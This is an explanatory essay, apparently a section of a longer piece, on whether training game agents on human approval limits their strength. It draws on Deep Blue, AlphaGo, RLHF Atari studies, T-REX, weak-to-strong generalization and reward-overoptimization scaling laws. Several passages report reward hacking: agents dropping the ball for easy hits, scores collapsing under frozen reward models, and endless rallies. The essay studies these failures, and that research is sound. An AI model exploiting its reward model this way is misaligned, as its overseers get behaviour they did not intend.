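The most famous program with this type of evaluation is Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Plaat traces its combination of search and evaluation to a design that Alan Turing proposed in the early 1950s. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the strongest chess programs before AlphaZero still combined search with evaluations that human experts had refined over decades.

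Deep Blue is the strongest counterexample to a simple version of the ceiling claim. None of the people who worked on its evaluation could have beaten Kasparov in a match. They put their opinions about pawns, open files and exposed kings into a formula, which the program applied to far more positions than a person could look at. Nobody trained Deep Blue with approval reward, but its evaluation was similar in that people had decided in advance what a good position looks like.

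Search can correct errors in such a formula. Suppose White can capture a queen but will be checkmated two moves later. A formula that counts pieces will rate the capture highly, but a program that looks four moves ahead will find the checkmate and reject the capture.

This works far better in chess than in Go. According to Silver, Huang and colleagues, a typical position has about 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go. Checking every line eight moves ahead would mean looking at about 2 trillion lines in chess and nearly 7 million times as many in Go. Good programs skip most lines, but the gap remains enormous. A formula for Go is also much harder to write, because the stones are all alike and their value depends on the stones around them.

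#### How results got in

Deep Blue also used the rules of chess alongside human judgment. When its search reached checkmate, the rules determined who had won, and the program worked backwards from that result, so part of its evaluation was exact. This part needed no training and didn't depend on any rater's opinion. In sharp positions where one side was attacking the king, it could decide which move the program played.

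Game results can also influence the formula through the people who write it, even if the weights aren't trained automatically on wins and losses. Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov in 1996, and its developers used what they learned to revise it before the rematch.

Stockfish's developers used game results much more systematically, even before the program had a neural network. For years, they have tested proposed changes by having the new version play thousands of games against the old one, and they generally keep a change only if it passes. Although people invented the features and suggested most of the changes, this testing makes Stockfish's evaluation in those years a poor example of unaided human judgment, and Deep Blue is a better example, though not a pure one.

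Even with all this help, Stockfish 8 lost decisively to AlphaZero, whose evaluation came entirely from self-play. The hand-written evaluation probably held Stockfish back, but it still played at a level no human could match. If approval has a similar effect on an agent that searches well, it could limit the agent and still let it play well above the raters' level.

An agent trained on approval would be weaker without search, because it would have to rely on its raters' judgment at every move. Even AlphaGo Zero, whose network had learned from game results, was far weaker without its search. Nobody has measured how much strength an agent trained on approval would lose.

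A Go program can also search by following lines to the end of the game and averaging the results, much as in a backgammon rollout. Eric Jang describes this basic method in his interview with Dwarkesh. Programs such as Pachi had reached a strong amateur level this way.

The first AlphaGo combined the method with its value network. At the end of each line, it finished the game with a policy that had learned from human moves. This policy predicted human moves only 24.2% of the time, but it could choose a move in two millionths of a second. AlphaGo then averaged the value network's estimate with the result of the finished game. The combination won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two. If raters had replaced the value network, the result of a finished game would still have made up half of every evaluation.

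## Experiments with agents trained on human feedback

Researchers have trained video-game agents on people's judgments, much as Karpathy imagined for Go. Atari games suit such experiments because they have a score, which researchers can hide from the agent during training and use afterwards to measure how well it plays.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on human feedback in seven games. Contractors had to play a game for five minutes before judging it. They then watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip in which better things happened. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so the 5,500 comparisons for a game took about five hours. A reward model learned to predict the contractors' choices, and the agent learned to maximize the predicted reward. The contractors kept comparing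 clips during training, so the reward model also learned from the agent's latest play.

The reward model scores every moment of each clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula compares the two clips' totals. If raters keep choosing clips in which an enemy ship explodes, the model can fit their choices most easily by giving explosions a high score.

For comparison, other agents learned from the actual score or from the choices of a synthetic rater, a program that always picks the clip with more points. In Pong and the shooting game Beam Rider, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic comparisons matched or nearly matched those trained on the score. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, agents with a synthetic rater came close but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a great deal but never matched the agents trained on the score.

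In most games, agents trained with human raters did about as well as those trained with the synthetic rater, or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the agent with human raters never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent with human raters beat the one trained on the score. Passing another car by accident is difficult, so the score gave that agent little to learn from, while the raters rewarded any progress towards passing. But a different learning algorithm trained on the score did about as well as the agent with human raters, so approval may only have made the game easier to learn. Each result with human raters comes from a single run.

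### Why a clip is easier to judge than a Go move

Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score on the screen so that the reward model couldn't read it. Raters had to judge by events, and their instructions told them to consider only what they saw in the clip and ignore how the agent had got into the situation. In Beam Rider, a rater doesn't need to be good at the game to recognize whether an enemy ship or the player's ship has exploded.

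Reinforcement learning handled the planning. The agent could learn a maneuver that looked pointless if it led to an explosion seconds later, without raters having to judge whether it was promising.

An Atari rater can report what has just happened in a clip, but a Go rater has to predict how the game will go. A clip of 25 Go moves might show a capture, but the capture may be a mistake, and most of the territory isn't settled until much later. By Silver and Sutton's standard, the Atari rater's report is close to a grounded reward, so the successes in Atari are not counterexamples to their claim that human judgment puts a ceiling on an agent's performance.

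### Agents against an expert player

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added a human player to the comparison. An expert game tester recorded several rounds of each of nine Atari games. The agents first learned to imitate the tester, then trained on up to 6,800 comparisons, which covered less than 1% of their play. In most runs, a synthetic rater judged the comparisons. The table compares those agents with the tester and with agents trained by a similar method on the true score.

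| Game | Tester's average | Tester's best | Agent trained on comparisons | Agent trained on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 19,844 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 79 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 803 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 99,320 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 34,900 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 74,456 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
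| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 99,450 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 101,120 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play in Pong and Enduro, meaning that the agents beat the tester. They don't claim it for Breakout, where the agent only slightly beat the tester's best game and results varied widely between runs. In the other six games, the agents trained on comparisons scored far below the tester's best.

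But in five of those six, the agents trained on the score also fell short of the tester, so the learning methods of 2018 were evidently part of the problem. A year later, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reported that DeepMind's MuZero, trained on the score, reached about 455,000 in Beam Rider, where the paper's human reference score was about 17,000. We can therefore infer little from a weaker algorithm's score of 4,100 about what comparisons could achieve with a better one.

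The largest shortfall was in Seaquest, where the agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air. This was partly because the researchers had hidden the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty, which it could offset by shooting more enemies. Comparisons also didn't capture how much more the agent would earn by collecting divers and surfacing, because a rater who prefers 11 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 100 points to 10.

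The synthetic rater knew the score, so the wins over the tester by agents it trained show only that comparisons can convey a good reward. The results with human raters are more relevant to Go. Enduro was the only game where agents beat the tester under every training arrangement, including the one with human raters. An agent trained partly on human approval can therefore play better than an expert, though this expert was relatively weak at Enduro. The paper doesn't report how well the raters played.

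Beating people at these games also depends heavily on fast reactions and steady steering. A rater can see one car overtake another without being able to drive that well.

### Biased raters and exploited reward models

Agents trained on human feedback did clearly worse than those trained on synthetic feedback in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the human raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires exploring a maze of rooms, the raters punished deaths although the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive.

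Ibarz and colleagues also tested the effect of random labeling mistakes. Their raters mislabeled 5% to 10% of the clips, and random errors at that rate had little effect except in Montezuma's Revenge. The damage in Pong and Breakout came from a consistent preference for hitting the ball, as one would expect from a shared bias. Like the Go rule about shoulder hits, this preference was usually reasonable, since a player who never hits the ball can't score.

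The researchers saw a different failure when they took the reward model from a successful run, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behavior that the reward model scored too highly. Christiano and colleagues saw a milder case in Pong when they used only comparisons collected at the start. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely.

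Ibarz and colleagues found that agents did not keep exploiting loopholes as long as raters continued to give feedback during training. When an agent used a loophole often enough, raters saw clips of it and marked it down. Karpathy's imagined Go program lacks this protection because its comparisons are collected in a single batch.

### Learning to outplay the demonstrators

An agent can also surpass the players it learns from if their games are ranked by how well they went. Brown, Goo and colleagues tested this with a method called T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). The method starts from twelve recorded games ranked from worst to best, which give only 66 comparisons. A reward model learns to assign a higher total reward to fragments of the better games than to fragments of the worse ones. A new agent then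 trains on the predicted reward, with no further feedback.

The recordings came from partly trained agents. In one experiment, Brown and colleagues ranked the recordings by the true score. In another, crowdworkers watched pairs of games and said which was better. Each pair got six votes, and the majority decided.

| Game | Best recording | Agent, ranking by score | Crowdworkers' accuracy | Agent, ranking by crowdworkers |
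|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

The agent beat the best recording in seven of the eight games with rankings by score, and in five with rankings by crowdworkers. These figures are for the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate the agent's typical performance.

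Of all the screens the researchers checked, the reward model for Space Invaders gave the highest reward to one with no aliens left, although none of the twelve recordings contained such a screen. The model had apparently learned that fewer aliens are better, which remained true beyond the skill level of the recorded players.

Other learned rules stopped holding. The Pong model, trained on games ranked by score, came to give higher ratings to long games without a clear winner, and the Hero agent scored nothing. In Q\*bert, the model predicted poorly outside the recordings, yet the agent learned to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board. None of the recorded players had done this, and it raised the score to forty times their best. An agent trained on feedback had found a new strategy, though the model's poor predictions suggest that luck played a part.

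The crowdworkers' accuracy did not reliably predict the agent's performance. The agent did as well as with the true ranking in Beam Rider, where the workers ranked only 63% of the pairs correctly, but got worse in Pong, where they were right 80% of the time. The 63% is surprisingly low for a majority vote. If the workers' errors were independent and all pairs equally hard, a majority vote would reach 63% even if each worker were barely better than guessing, at about 55%.

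All of these recordings were weak. The best one in Beam Rider scored less than a tenth of what a good human player does, so the crowdworkers were choosing the better of two bad players. Brown and colleagues also used recordings of human novices, ranked by score, and the agent beat the best novice in three of five games. Amateur Go players could probably rank beginners' games in the same way and train an agent that outplays the beginners. Training an agent to surpass professionals by ranking their games is harder, because the habits that make a champion better than an ordinary professional may not be the ones that would make an agent better than the champion.

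### Chess puzzles labeled by a weaker model

A weak network teaching a strong one is a closer analogy to a human teaching a superhuman program. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with language models of very different sizes (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023). One task was to find the best first move in a chess puzzle.

They trained a small model, the supervisor, on 50,000 puzzles with the correct answers. It then gave its own answers to another 50,000 puzzles, mistakes included, and a larger model, the student, trained on those. A third model, of the student's size, trained on correct answers to show what the student could have achieved. The measure of success is the share of the gap that the student closes:

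gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (model trained on correct answers − supervisor)

In an invented example, the supervisor solves 40% of the test puzzles, the student 52%, and the model trained on correct answers 70%. The student has recovered 12 of the 30 points between the supervisor and that model, or 40% of the gap, while a student that only matched its supervisor would have recovered 0%.

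When the student was only somewhat larger than the supervisor, it could recover more than 40% of the gap. With the smallest supervisors, the student recovered almost nothing. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share. On language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, larger students recovered a larger share, and the largest often recovered more than half.

Some models trained on the answers of very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model without that training. The models had already learned a good deal about chess from games by players rated 1800 or higher, and the bad answers had apparently taught them to use less of that knowledge.

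Increasing model size in smaller steps helped. The supervisor taught a slightly larger model, which taught a larger one, and so on up to the final student. Each step used 50,000 new puzzles. The largest students gained the most, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of leveling off.

These results support a weak version of the ceiling claim in chess, since students gained little from much weaker supervisors. But the labels were moves, so the students learned to imitate a player, and nobody rated the moves they chose themselves. *Trust Functions* (2026), which also tests chess puzzles, presents a method that learns when to trust weak supervisors. Its subtitle claims "near-lossless" generalization, which would be a large improvement on the 2023 results.

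### How optimization spoils a reward model

The frozen reward models in the Atari experiments failed at some point during training, but the experiments didn't measure how the failure depends on the amount of optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this for language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so a large reward model replaced the human raters. Smaller reward models learned to predict its choices from 100,000 comparisons, the same number as in Karpathy's example, with a tenth held back for testing.

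The researchers then optimized a language model for a small reward model's score and used the large reward model to score the same answers. The large model's score rose at first, leveled off and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

They used two methods of optimization. In the first, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favorite. The second is reinforcement learning. The large model's score R followed these curves:

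best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures drift from the starting policy (the ln(1/p) in the usual drift penalty). The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and how much data it was trained on. With best-of-n, R peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

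If α were 1 and β were 0.25 (invented figures), the best-of-n curve would peak at d = 2, where R = 1, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking from 60,000 answers would give d = 3.2 and about R = 0.66, losing a third of the improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

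Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model noticeably more than a smaller one. The usual protection, penalizing drift from the starting policy, worked no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

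For the true score to fall, the reward model must make worse errors on the unusual answers that optimization finds. Ordinary random noise wouldn't explain the fall. Suppose the predicted score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the true score's variance. Each additional predicted point then brings on average 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 true points. The prediction is too optimistic, but more optimization still raises the true score on average.

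Because the large reward model replaced human raters, these experiments measure how far the trained policy departs from its raters' opinion, but not whether that opinion is right. For a Go agent, any bias the raters shared would weaken its play further.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same problem in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

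*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds how the limit depends on the number of comparisons. With M comparisons and a maximum divergence K from the starting policy, performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

If the law is taken literally, with natural logarithms, 100,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 11.5 from the starting policy, beyond which there is no further benefit. Increasing the number of comparisons to ten million would raise performance by only 18%. The law closely fitted experiments in which a much larger model again supplied the judgments. It suggests that collecting more opinions from the same raters soon brings little further benefit, even if the raters are right.

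### Language models with a chess engine as rater

Recent experiments have used a strong chess engine, which rates moves better than any human could, to rate the moves of language models. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) compares two kinds of reward. The sparse reward is 1 if the model finds the best move and 0 otherwise. The dense reward is the chance of winning after the move, as estimated by an expert network.

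In an invented example, the best move in a position wins 60% of the time, another wins 59% and a blunder wins 10%. The sparse reward gives the second move and the blunder the same score. The dense reward scores them at 0.59 and 0.10, so the model can learn to avoid the blunder even if it never finds the best move.

Other projects use rewards between these extremes. *ChessArena* (2025) rewards any of the engine's top moves and gives some credit for any legal move. *VAM* (2026) compares rewards based on the move's rank, the win rate and the expected score, which counts a draw as half a win. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), the engine's first choice earns 1, its second 0.5 and its third 0.25. The researchers adopted this scale after training collapsed when they rewarded only the first choice.

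A superhuman rater has not been enough to produce strong play. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes earlier work in which a language model that reasoned about chess in words stopped improving well below expert level. The researchers blamed gaps in what the model understood about chess before reinforcement learning began. The newer model's accuracy also leveled off, though training reduced its illegal moves and stopped it from falsely claiming checkmate.

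These models fell short even though their reward came from chess rules and engines, not human judgments of moves. An agent trained on human approval could fall short in the same way, as Tesauro's backgammon networks did, and it would then be a mistake to blame the raters. Language models are also a poor substitute for a Go program like AlphaGo, which had a network built for the board and used search.

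### What carries over to Go

Nobody appears to have trained a modern Go or chess program on experts' ratings of its moves and measured how strong it became. The closest attempts in chess, by Wirth and Fürnkranz and in *SentiMATE*, used marks and comments that people had written for human readers. The evidence therefore has to come from the experiments with Atari games and language models, and some of their lessons apply to Go better than others.

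Collecting new human comparisons during training should also help against absurd moves in Go. Subtler exploits would be harder to stop, because professionals often make moves that lower their own chance of winning by a few percentage points without noticing. In Atari, by contrast, raters could see a useless rally or a lost life in a two-second clip.

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured probably applies to search too, because a Go program that examines 60,000 positions and favours the highest-scoring ones does something similar to best-of-n. Moves are easy to rate near the end of the game, which would delay the fall and might prevent it there.

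How to apply the limit on drift is less clear. If an agent always plays a move that its starting policy chose half the time, its divergence from that policy grows by ln 2, or 0.69, with each move and reaches 69 after a hundred moves. That is six times what 100,000 comparisons would support if each compared two whole games. Raters who compare single positions give more detailed information, but the law of 2026 doesn't cover how far that would extend the limit.

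The chess puzzles suggest that the agent's prior knowledge matters a great deal. A Go agent that first learned from professionals' games could probably outplay amateur raters, because their approval would mostly need to bring out skill it already has. If the raters are the best players in the world, no human games contain better moves than theirs, so the agent has to discover such moves during training.

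The wins over the tester in Pong and Enduro are the least useful guide to how a Go agent trained on expert approval would have fared. An agent can beat a person at those games by doing what everyone knows is right, only faster and more precisely. A Go agent has a similar advantage because it never gets tired or careless, but quick reactions won't help it choose between a shoulder hit and a safer move.
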